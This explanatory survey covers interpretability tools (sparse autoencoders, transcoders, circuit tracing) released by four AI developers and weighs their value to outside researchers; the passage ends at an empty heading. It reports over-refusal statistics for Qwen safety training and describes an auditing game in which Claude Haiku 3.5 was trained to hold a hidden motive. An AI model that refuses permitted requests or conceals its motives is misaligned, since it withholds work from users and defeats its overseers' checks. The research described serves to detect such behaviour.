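# Interpretability Tools Released by AI Developers and Their Value to Outside Research

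## What is released and what outside researchers need

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by studying the numbers inside it. For large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, this work needs specialised tools, some of which take a great deal of computing to build. Since 2024, four developers of leading models have released some of their tools for free: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind) and Alibaba (which develops Qwen). The releases range from a program for inspecting a small model from 2019 to software that describes a model's internal state in English. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), which announced the first large suite, offers it as help for "the safety community". Much of that community consists of outside researchers, people the releasing company does not employ, such as academics, students and staff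 of non-profits or rival firms. How they can use a release depends on what its tools operate on.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In Qwen3-8B, one of the models that the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers, each list has 4,096 numbers and the stack has 36 layers. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "it" can include what the model has already computed about the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer then does further computation on each token's list separately.

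Each sublayer reads the list and adds something to it without overwriting it, and the running total is the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the technical paper behind Google's suite, calls the residual stream the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, and notes that a single sublayer typically contributes only a small fraction of the total. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

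An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. Researchers can record it from the residual stream or from the output of either sublayer. Anyone who can run the model can do this with a few lines of code, but interpreting the numbers is difficult.

A neuron is a single unit of the network and contributes a single number. Google DeepMind explains that neurons are active for many unrelated concepts, not for one each as early interpretability researchers had hoped. A researcher therefore learns very little from seeing that such a neuron is active. The connections between neurons are no easier to interpret. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) notes that each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others.

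### Probes, steering and sparse latents

Researchers can get around the problem by looking for patterns across the whole list of activations instead of studying single neurons. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a known property, such as whether the model has just read a true or a false sentence. Training one takes little compute, but the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for and collect labelled examples of it. A working probe also does not show whether the model uses the information. To test that, researchers can use steering, which means adding a pattern to the activations or removing one while the model runs and checking whether the output changes.

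Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are useful when researchers don't yet know what to look for. In Google DeepMind's example, a model will draw on the concept of relativity when writing about Einstein but almost certainly not when writing about omelettes. Each activation should therefore be a mixture of only a few of the many concepts the model can represent. An SAE is a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned set. Researchers then work out what a latent responds to by reading the passages on which it is most active. One of Google's latents was active on "hot" in "hot cakes" and on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", so it apparently has to do with idioms.

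Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for a direction an SAE has learned and "feature" for a concept the model itself is supposed to represent. The distinction is worth keeping because researchers hope the two coincide, but training an SAE doesn't guarantee that they do.

Researchers can also use latents to steer a model. In one case the Qwen Team studied, a Qwen3 model was given an English prompt and switched to Chinese partway through its answer. The team ranked the latents by how active they were, found a Chinese-language one near the top, and suppressed it. The answer then stayed in English.

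### What a release can contain

A paper alone lets an outsider check the reasoning and, with enough money, rebuild the tool. That is often enough for probes and steering, but SAEs are much harder to rebuild. Google stored about 20 pebibytes of activations to train its first suite. Papers also leave out details. *Qwen-Scope* mentions that the team filtered out extremely large activations before training, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it omits the exact threshold, so nobody can repeat the procedure precisely.

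Trained weights, the numbers that make up the finished tool, remove most of the cost for outside researchers and let them measure the tools independently. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ran 44 released SAEs, including Google's and OpenAI's, on the same public collection of Wikipedia text and scored them all the same way. Reading the developers' papers could not have produced that comparison, because each paper reports results on text its developer chose. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, mostly used text from the same distribution as the training data of an earlier Gemma model.

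Developers can release two kinds of code. Code for using a tool saves outside researchers some weeks of programming. Training code lets them build the tool for models the developer never covered, which they can't do with the weights alone. For some methods, this is most of the value. For example, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), an Anthropic method, reads an activation as a ranked list of words that the activation disposes the model to say. It must be fitted separately for each model, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools.

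Stored data can include a catalogue of examples. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, a program for investigating small models, came with the passages that most strongly activate each neuron, attention head and latent, according to the copy of its documentation at Ecosyste.ms. Without these passages, an outsider would have to run a large body of text through the model to find out what a latent responds to. Companies are much less forthcoming about the text they trained their tools on. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the training data of both Google suites and of Qwen-Scope as proprietary, so an outsider who finds a strange latent can't check whether it reflects the model or some peculiarity of the text. As a partial exception, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) took the user prompts for the chat-model SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* from two public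 datasets.

A hosted demo helps only people who lack the weights or don't know how to use them. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* advertises the Neuronpedia demo of Gemma Scope as a way to explore latents without writing code. But demo users can explore only what the host has loaded so far. Google released the complete weights for Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, but Neuronpedia expected to continue uploading data and generating labels until late January, according to its *Gemma Scope 2* page.

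Tutorials help people enter the field. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by the team that made the suite, links to a notebook that readers can run in a browser and mentions that ARENA, a training programme for alignment researchers, will move its course material to the new suite. Licences determine what people may do with the released material. Google released both Gemma Scope suites under CC-BY-4.0, which allows almost any reuse with credit. The Gemma 2 models have a separate custom licence, so researchers who use them with Gemma Scope must comply with both licences.

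### Why the model has to be open too

A latent is a direction in the activations of one layer of one model, and it has no meaning in another layer or in another company's model. SAEs transfer better between closely related models. Developers first train a base model to continue text and then tune it into a chat model, and McDougall and colleagues could make SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by training the base versions' SAEs a little further. Researchers still care whether SAEs match the exact model, though. Qwen-Scope covers the base versions of Qwen3, while *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* presents SAEs for the chat versions, on the grounds that these are closer to what people use.

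An outside researcher who wants to use a tool made for a particular model needs to record that model's activations, which requires its weights. Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-2 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-4 and Claude are closed, so a customer sends text to the company's servers and gets back text but not activations.

For *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, the largest with 16 million latents. It released the full GPT-2 set, but for GPT-4 it put up a viewer for browsing latents and the documents that activate them. A visitor can see, for example, that one latent is active on phrases about people being flawed, but can't try a new sentence, steer GPT-4 with the latent, or find out how often it is active where the label doesn't fit. That last check matters because OpenAI reports that many latents also activate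 on text unrelated to their apparent concept. Publishing the GPT-4 autoencoder's weights would hardly have helped, because nobody outside OpenAI has GPT-4 activations to put into it.

There is a further obstacle to releasing natural language autoencoders (NLAs). An NLA is a pair of models, one that turns an activation into text and one that rebuilds the activation from the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), both start as copies of the model under study. To release an NLA for Claude, Anthropic would have to release modified copies of Claude.

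Anthropic's releases pair findings about Claude with tools for other companies' models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) presents a library that draws attribution graphs for a Gemma and a Llama model. These graphs show which latents influenced which others on one prompt. The Gemma graphs rely on transcoders that Google had trained for Gemma Scope; a transcoder is a sparse network that imitates an MLP sublayer. Outsiders can use the library to test Anthropic's methods, but not its statements about Claude. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which introduced the J-lens, reports that Neel Nanda, the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. The replication is good evidence that the effect is not peculiar to Claude, but only indirect evidence about Claude itself.

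OpenAI's weight-sparse models avoid the matching problem because they are themselves the models under study. They are small language models in which OpenAI forced most of the connections to zero so that people could follow the rest. OpenAI released the models' weights with *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), so outsiders can examine every part of the models. However, they are far smaller than the models people worry about.

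### The main releases, 2024 to 2026

The sequence starts with *Transformer Debugger* (2024), posted on 12 March 2024. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes what the company believes was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory up to then. Alibaba Cloud dates the Qwen-Scope report to April 2026. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) mentions only "several open models". A commenter in a Hacker News thread about it links to the files and lists the four models in the table.

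| Date | Release | Model covered | Parts released | Parts withheld or not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | OpenAI: *Transformer Debugger* | GPT-2 | Viewer, server, code for running the models and their SAEs, stored examples; MIT licence | No coverage of GPT-4 |
| June 2024 | OpenAI: GPT-2 autoencoders | GPT-2 small; GPT-4 in the viewer only | Paper, code, GPT-2 SAE weights, viewer | GPT-4 and the weights of its SAEs |
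| July 2024 | Google DeepMind: Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; some layers of 27B | Paper, SAE weights, some transcoders, tutorial, demo; CC-BY-4.0 | Training text |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: circuit-tracing library | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Code, demo notebook, hosted interface, example graphs | Claude and the tools trained on it |
| November 2025 | OpenAI: weight-sparse models | The sparse models themselves | Paper, model weights, isolated circuits, code for viewing them | Training code is not among the listed parts |
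| December 2025 | Google DeepMind: Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, all sizes from 270M to 27B, base and chat | Paper, weights of SAEs, transcoders and multi-layer tools, tutorial, demo; CC-BY-4.0 | Text behind the base-model tools |
| April 2026 | Alibaba: *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Report, SAE weights for every layer | Training text, exact filtering threshold |
| May 2026 | Anthropic: NLAs | Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Llama 3.3 70B | Paper, training code, trained NLAs, demo | NLAs for Claude |
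| July 2026 | Anthropic: J-lens | Open-weight models, with a separate fit for each | Paper, code, demo | Claude and the lenses fitted to it |

Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, has posts up to 9 November 2026, and none of their titles mentions a later suite from any of the four companies.

### What to compare a release with

People might have done the same work without a released tool, so a list of what they did with it doesn't show how much the release was worth. Each developer could, for example, have published only the paper and left outsiders to build the tool, or kept the work in-house and studied its own models instead of packaging and documenting the tool.

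Compared with publishing only a paper, releasing a tool adds the most value when outsiders couldn't or wouldn't have built it themselves. Cost is a decent guide to this, and by that measure the big SAE suites are strong candidates. But outsiders do build some tools themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that while they were developing NLAs, another researcher, Chalnev, independently arrived at a closely related method. In a case like that, the release may have brought the work forward and widened access to it, which is useful, but less so than making the work possible.

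The in-house alternative is harder to judge, since the developer's own staff have access to the models that matter most. Anthropic used NLAs in its safety checks of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. When an early version answered English prompts in Russian, the NLA's text suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, and researchers then traced the behaviour to faulty training examples. An outsider with the same tool could not have taken that second step without the training data. But there are many more outside researchers, and they have less at stake in a tool's success. Outside use also matters more when a developer loses interest in a line of research. By the time of *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google's team had made fundamental SAE research a lower priority and hoped the suite would still be useful to others, so outside use is a large part of the case for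 that release.

The number of papers is a poor measure of progress in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to detect when they don't. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality, so a paper can improve a score without helping anyone understand a model better. Plenty of worthwhile work with these tools is also ordinary product development. *Qwen-Scope* includes safety applications, but it also uses latents to find redundant test questions and to stop a model from repeating itself endlessly.

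A stricter standard is whether a result lets someone discover or fix unsafe behaviour that simpler methods, such as probes or reading the model's written reasoning, would have missed. OpenAI concedes that attempts to reverse-engineer models have "so far been less immediately useful" than reading their reasoning. Anthropic's auditing game for NLAs is a suitable format for such a test. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, then set an automated auditor to find it. With NLAs, but without access to the training data that had implanted the motive, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts. Without NLAs, it succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Those are low rates on what Anthropic itself calls a toy model, but the game has a known right answer and a comparison group, and outsiders could set it up on an open-weight model.

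Negative results can meet the standard too. NLA outputs sometimes include details that are nowhere in the text, and an outsider who shows when that happens helps anyone who would otherwise trust the output in a safety check. Google DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucination, on secrets stored in a model and on training safer models. These are the right subjects, and Gemma Scope deserves the credit to the extent that the researchers needed its SAEs to get their results.

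## Sparse autoencoder suites from Google DeepMind and Alibaba

Google DeepMind's two Gemma Scope suites and Alibaba's Qwen-Scope use the same few equations. They differ mainly in which activations the developer trained on and how it kept the number of active latents low.

### How an SAE rewrites an activation

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, and gives each of the SAE's $M$ latents a strength. $M$ is the SAE's width and is much larger than $n$. The decoder then uses the strengths to build $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original activation. Lieberum and colleagues write this as

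$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The two $W$s are matrices and the two $b$s are lists of offsets, and training sets all four. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one latent's direction. Most of the strengths in $f(x)$ are zero.

The function $\sigma$ decides which latents are active. Early SAEs used a ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero, and added a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The trouble with that penalty is that an SAE can reduce it by understating the strength of a latent that is rightly active. Google's SAEs use a JumpReLU instead, which gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged and any other score becomes zero:

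$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \text{ if } z > \theta, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Training then minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is $\lambda$ times the number of active latents. This penalty doesn't depend on how strongly each latent activates, so it doesn't push the SAE to understate activation strengths.

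As a toy example, suppose an activation has only three numbers, $x = (2, 1, 0.3)$, and the SAE has four latents. For simplicity, the offsets are zero and each latent's encoder weights equal its direction. (Google also starts training with matching weights, but lets them diverge.) Multiplying the activation by a latent's direction, number by number, and adding the results gives that latent's raw score.

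| Latent | Direction | Raw score | Threshold | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0 |

Only A and B pass their thresholds. The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0, 0.3) and a squared error of 0.09. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the loss is 0.09 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.49. Lowering C's threshold would remove the error but raise the loss to 0.60, so C is better left off. If $\lambda$ is 0.05 instead, including C gives the lower loss, 0.15 rather than 0.19. The developer's choice of $\lambda$ therefore determines how much detail the SAE keeps, and no single value suits every purpose.

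Latent D shows why the latents need separate thresholds. Its score is as high as A's, but only because its direction overlaps with those of A and B. With the same weights and a plain ReLU, all four latents would be active, D would add an unneeded (1.2, 1.6, 0) to the reconstruction, and the squared error would rise to 4.

Thresholds are hard to train because moving one slightly usually doesn't change which latents are active, so the loss has no slope for training to follow. Lieberum and colleagues use an approximate slope in a narrow band around each threshold, a method called a straight-through estimator. Reconstructions suffer if the band is too wide, but if it is too narrow, the thresholds don't train at all and the SAE fails to become sparse.

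### Measuring what the reconstruction loses

Developers use two main measures of how much an SAE loses. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the SAE's average squared error divided by the error from always guessing the dataset's average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

An SAE with an FVU of 0 reconstructs activations perfectly, while one with an FVU of 1 does no better than the constant guess. In the toy case, if the average activation were all zeros, the FVU for that one activation would be 0.09 / 5.09, or about 1.8%.

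FVU treats all errors alike, although a model may depend heavily on some parts of an activation and ignore others. Delta loss accounts for this by measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token when researchers replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction as the model runs. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If that probability falls from 50% to 45%, the loss on that token rises by about 0.11.

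FVU and delta loss can disagree. Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly the same for SAEs on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, but delta loss was consistently higher on the residual stream. They suspect this is because the residual stream is a bottleneck. They also tried SAEs from the base version of Gemma 2 9B on text written by the chat version. Predictions were hardly any worse than with SAEs trained on the chat version, but the gap in FVU was larger. One explanation they offer is that chat training adds some new features that matter little for predicting the next token. A safety researcher might want exactly those features, so a low delta loss alone doesn't show that a base-model SAE is good enough for studying a chatbot.

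Neither number measures whether people can understand the latents. Human raters who judged latents from three layers of Gemma 2 9B found JumpReLU latents about as interpretable as those from two rival designs, so JumpReLU's advantage is only a slightly better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The SAEs did worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because Google trained them on mostly English text. The first Gemma Scope is therefore likely to make larger errors on other languages.

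### What went into Gemma Scope

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP sublayer, and the residual stream after both. Each site has a narrow SAE with about 16,000 latents and a wide one with about 65,000 (for the 2B model) or 131,000 (for the 9B model). The two models have 26 and 42 layers, which makes 408 SAEs, and the "more than 400" in the main release also include a few dozen at extra widths and layers. Google trained several versions of each with different values of $\lambda$, so the full release has more than 2,000. The 27B model has SAEs at only three layers, all on the residual stream.

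The narrow SAEs trained on 4 billion tokens each, most of the others on 8 billion, and the widest, with about a million latents, on 16 billion. Google ran the text through Gemma once and saved the activations to disk. An activation in the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, and each number takes 4 bytes:

8,000,000,000 × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 115 trillion bytes ≈ 104 TiB

That figure, which the paper rounds to 100 TiB, covers one site in one layer. With 126 sites, the 9B model needs about 13 PiB, and the paper gives a total of about 17 PiB for the two smaller models. The rest of the roughly 20 PiB comes from the 27B model, spare tokens and longer training runs for some SAEs.

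Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Storing them also let the team retrain SAEs at will. The disks had to be fast, because training a single SAE on the 9B model without delays required reading more than 1 GiB per second.

The developers published two figures for the computing cost. The paper says that Gemma Scope took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020. In their announcement, Lieberum and colleagues put it at about 15% of the compute for Gemma 2 9B. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per training token, makes it possible to compare them. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.2 × 10²³ operations, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²². Gemma 2 9B has about 9 billion parameters and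 trained on 8 trillion tokens, which gives 4.3 × 10²³, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²². The two figures agree. (The second leaves out the cost of running the larger model whose predictions Gemma 2 9B learned to imitate.)

A single SAE takes much less compute to train. According to the paper, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,000 latents on the 9B model. At that rate, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours. A university group could manage that if it had the activations ready, but it couldn't easily repeat the job for every site, layer and sparsity level, which researchers need in order to follow a computation through the whole model. The paper-only alternative is therefore realistic for a project that needs a single layer, but much less so for one that needs them all.

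Even finished SAEs can take a lot of computing resources to run. An SAE with a million latents on Gemma 2 9B has about 7.5 billion parameters, nearly as many as the model. However, Lieberum and colleagues found that halving the numerical precision of both the SAE and the model made a negligible difference to accuracy, so users can halve the memory they need.

### Feature splitting and absorption

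At a given L0, a wider SAE reconstructs activations more accurately, but it isn't always the better choice, because its extra latents don't always capture extra concepts. In feature splitting, one latent in a narrow SAE corresponds to several specialised latents in a wider one. For example, a narrow SAE might have a single latent for chemistry where a wider one has separate latents for acids, metals and drugs. Neither is wrong, but a researcher looking for the latent that represents chemistry would find one in the narrow SAE and several partial matches in the wider one.

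The sparsity penalty probably leads SAEs to use their extra width in this way. If red triangles are common in the data, an SAE can represent one with separate "red" and "triangle" latents, for a penalty of $2\lambda$, or with a single "red triangle" latent, for a penalty of $\lambda$. The combined latent has the lower penalty even if the model represents colour and shape separately. Lieberum and colleagues say it is unclear whether this helps or harms practical uses. To let others study it, they released a set of SAEs trained on the same layer, with widths that double from about 16,000 to 524,000.

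Feature absorption is a related failure in which a general latent stays off for some inputs that fit its label. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active whenever "short" appears. But if training adds the begins-with-S direction to the "short" latent, the general latent can switch off for that word. The reconstruction is just as good, and the loss is lower by $\lambda$ because one fewer latent is active.

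This is a serious problem for using a latent as an alarm. A latent that appears to represent "request for dangerous information" could be inactive on one kind of dangerous request because a more specific latent activates instead. Reading the passages where the latent is most active would not reveal the gap, since it works on all of them.

### What Gemma Scope 2 changed

Gemma Scope 2 covers a newer family of models, Gemma 3, far more fully than the first suite covered its own. It includes SAEs for every layer and all three sites in all five model sizes. Google included the larger models mainly because some behaviour appears only at scale. Google DeepMind says it trained over a trillion parameters and stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce the suite. That is about five times as much data as for the first suite.

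Gemma Scope 2 also covers chat models much better. The first Gemma Scope had chat SAEs for only three layers of one model, and Google trained them on web-style documents wrapped in chat formatting. For Gemma Scope 2, Google had the Gemma 3 chat models answer real user prompts and trained the new SAEs on those conversations. This is the change with the clearest value for safety research, because refusals and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) occur in conversations.

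The new suite also has a different sparsity penalty. With the original loss, a developer picks $\lambda$ and has to accept whatever L0 results. The Google DeepMind technical paper replaces the second term with one that has a target, $L_0^\star$:

$$\lambda \cdot \frac{2}{L_0^\star}\left(\lVert f(x) \rVert_0 - L_0^\star\right)^2$$

With a target of 50 active latents per token, a token with 40 or 60 incurs a penalty of $4\lambda$, and a token with 100 incurs $100\lambda$. This keeps the SAE near the target, which makes it easier to compare SAEs from different layers at a similar sparsity. A second penalty discourages latents that are active very often. The first suite had a cluster of these, and they tend to be slightly harder to interpret. By making this penalty strong enough, Google could eliminate every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens.

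To reduce absorption, Google used a version of Matryoshka training. In the standard method, the developer orders the latents and trains the first few thousand to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full width. The earliest latents have to capture broad concepts because they must work without the specialised ones. For example, a begins-with-S latent in the first group still has to fire on "short", because the first group can't use a "short" latent that appears only in later groups.

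Google's announcement presents Matryoshka training as a fix for certain flaws in the first suite, but the technical paper lists as an open problem whether the method helps with feature splitting, and it reports no measurement of absorption in the finished SAEs. It does show that early latents are active more often than late ones, as the method should produce. Outsiders who rely on a general latent should still test it on specific cases. Google included repeat training runs with different random starting points for some SAEs, so outsiders can also test whether a latent reappears.

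### Transcoders and tools that span layers

An SAE on an MLP's output shows which concepts come out of the MLP but not how the MLP computed them from its input. A transcoder is meant to show that computation. It has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and is trained to predict the MLP's output $y$, so its loss measures $\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2$ instead of $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$.

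Transcoders make it easier to trace influence from one layer to another. Suppose a latent in an early layer has a strength of 2 and direction $d$, and a latent in a later layer has encoder weights $e$. If the researcher holds the model's attention patterns fixed and ignores its rescaling of activations between layers, the early latent directly contributes $2 \times (e \cdot d)$ to the later one's score. Attribution graphs are based on adding up such contributions. The same calculation is much harder through an ordinary MLP, because the effect of one input depends on all the others.

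The first Gemma Scope included only one set of transcoders, for the 2B model. At the same L0, these transcoders increased the model's loss more than SAEs on the MLP output did. Earlier researchers had found the opposite on GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues listed several possible reasons, including that transcoders scale badly to modern models and that one of the two projects had a bug.

Gemma Scope 2 has transcoders for every layer of every model and adds a variant called a skip transcoder:

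$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x$$

The extra term handles the linear part of the MLP's computation, such as carrying information through in rotated form, so the latents can model the rest. Google found that skip transcoders had a lower FVU at the same L0. The drawback is that part of the computation now runs through a large matrix that no latent describes.

Some features persist through many layers, and SAEs trained on separate layers may each learn their own copy. Google therefore trained crosscoders, an architecture from Anthropic that uses one set of latents for several layers at once. Google's crosscoders cover four layers in each model, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth. Each latent reads from one of these layers and helps to reconstruct that layer and the later ones, so information from later layers isn't used to reconstruct earlier ones.

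A cross-layer transcoder (CLT), also from Anthropic, does the same for MLPs. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Google's CLTs cover the whole depth of the model, but only for the two smallest models, 270M and 1B, so outsiders who want CLTs for a 27B model will have to train them. Compute is the obvious obstacle, because the number of connections between layers grows with the square of the number of layers. Even for the small models, Google started from the weights of finished single-layer tools to save time. In a comparison on one prompt with the 1B chat model, CLTs needed fewer latents than ordinary transcoders to account for a given share of the influence on the output. This is weak evidence, but it matches what Anthropic had found.

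For finding or steering particular behaviours, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs from the four selected layers, with 262,000 latents and a "medium" L0 of 30 to 60. Google DeepMind's model card, the page that accompanies the downloadable files, gives almost the same advice but also recommends SAEs with 64,000 latents. For tracing computations, the announcement suggests skip transcoders on all layers, with only 16,000 latents because the computation needed for the analysis grows quickly with the number of latents. This is sensible starting advice, but the developers based it on general usefulness, not on a test of which SAE works best for any particular safety task.

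### Qwen-Scope

Alibaba's suite covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters. It has 14 groups of SAEs, two for each model, and each group has one SAE per layer, for a total of 544 SAEs. They are TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents on every token (50 or 100 here) instead of using thresholds.

Two of the models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, are mixture-of-experts models. Such a model replaces the single MLP in each layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. "A3B" means that about 3 billion parameters are active for any one token. Many leading models use this design, but neither Google suite includes one. For each of these two Qwen models, Alibaba offers a narrow SAE with 50 active latents and a wide one with 100. Because width and the number of active latents (L0) change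 together, an outsider can't tell which one caused a difference between the two SAEs.

In other respects Qwen-Scope is narrower than Google's suites. It includes only residual-stream SAEs, with no transcoders or crosscoders. Alibaba Cloud says it trained them on 0.5 billion tokens, an eighth of what Google used for its smallest Gemma Scope SAEs. Only the Qwen3.5-27B SAEs come from a chat version. For the other models, the *Qwen-Scope* model card describes base-model SAEs as reasonable for studying chat versions in most situations, which broadly matches what Lieberum and colleagues found for Gemma 2.

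The *Qwen-Scope* paper mostly covers four uses in model development, starting with steering. Besides suppressing unwanted Chinese text, the team amplified a latent for classical Chinese, which led the model to continue a modern story in a classical style. These are single examples without success rates, so they show that steering can work but not how often.

The second use is comparing benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, by the latents that their questions activate. If a small sample of questions activates most of a benchmark's latents, the remaining questions are probably redundant. The team checked this measure against a slower one, the minimum number of questions needed to rank 26 model checkpoints in the right order. Across 17 benchmarks, the two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.85, a useful result for anyone paying for evaluations. In a related analysis, the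 maths benchmark MATH activated 63% of the latents that GSM8K, an easier one, activates. The team's conclusion that a test suite with MATH can safely drop GSM8K is more doubtful, because more than a third of GSM8K's latents would be left uncovered.

The third use concerns data. To detect toxic text, the team looked for latents that were active more often on toxic examples than on clean ones, then flagged any text that activated at least one of the best few. On English text, this rule reached an F1 score above 0.90 (F1 combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect). It kept about 99% of its performance with 400 examples per language instead of 4,000. Latents chosen using English text worked fairly well on Russian and French but much less well on Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. The team didn't compare the rule with a probe trained on the same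 examples, so the result doesn't show that the SAE was needed.

The team also used latents to create safety training data. It found safety-related latents that the existing data never activated, had a language model write examples to match them, and kept only the examples that activated them. Qwen3-8B reached a safety accuracy of 77.75% when trained on 4,000 real and 4,000 synthetic examples, compared with 71.75% on 8,000 real examples and 78.75% on 120,000. Alibaba Cloud describes this as a roughly 15-fold gain in data efficiency, presumably by dividing 120,000 by 8,000.

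The accuracy figure is less impressive as a safety result because it averages performance on harmful and harmless prompts. Compared with 8,000 real examples, the new mixture cut wrongful refusals from 34.5% to 20.5%, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose slightly, from 22% to 24%. Random synthetic data gave only 72% accuracy, however, so selecting examples by latent did make a difference.

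The fourth use is training the model itself. To stop answers from switching to the wrong language, the team added a penalty on that language's latents during fine-tuning. For Qwen3-1.7B, this cut the share of answers with unwanted Chinese from 0.81% to 0.22%. For Qwen3-8B, the drop was only from 0.96% to 0.66%, and a simpler penalty the team tested for comparison reached 0.70%. The gains for Russian and Korean were larger.

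To stop endless repetition, the team used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to a prompt and learns from their scores. Repetition is rare, so the model has few chances to learn to avoid it. The team therefore amplified a repetition latent to make one answer in each group repeat itself. This reduced repetition much more than ordinary reinforcement learning did in all three models tested. An earlier attempt to steer the model towards better answers had failed because steering couldn't supply correct reasoning and made the text less fluent. It seems much easier to use a latent to cause bad behaviour than good behaviour. That is still useful for safety work, since researchers often need examples of rare failures. But the team again didn't test whether a simpler way of producing repetitive answers would work as well.

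Outsiders can repeat much of this, but they need to run the software themselves because, as of June 2026, visitors to the *Qwen-Scope* page on Neuronpedia could browse latents but couldn't enter new text.

Qwen-Scope's terms are less clear than the CC-BY-4.0 licence on Google's suites. Its model card lists the licence type as "other" and its name as "qwen". A general Qwen licence agreement from Alibaba Cloud requires companies to request permission for commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, but whether that condition applies depends on the licence file attached to each set of weights. The card also forbids using the tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for purposes other than scientific research, or to generate harmful information, including violent or discriminatory content. Violators automatically lose their authorisation, and Alibaba reserves the right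 to interpret the rule. A safety researcher who amplifies a toxicity latent to test a filter is doing science but also generating harmful text, and Alibaba would decide whether that breaks the rule.

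## Circuit tracing with Anthropic's open library

With an SAE, a researcher can see that a latent for Texas is active while a model answers a question about Dallas, but not what activated it or whether it affected the answer. Researchers use circuit tracing to work out those connections for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presented the method in March 2025, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two months later, Anthropic released a library that lets outsiders trace circuits in open-weight models.

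### From prompt to graph

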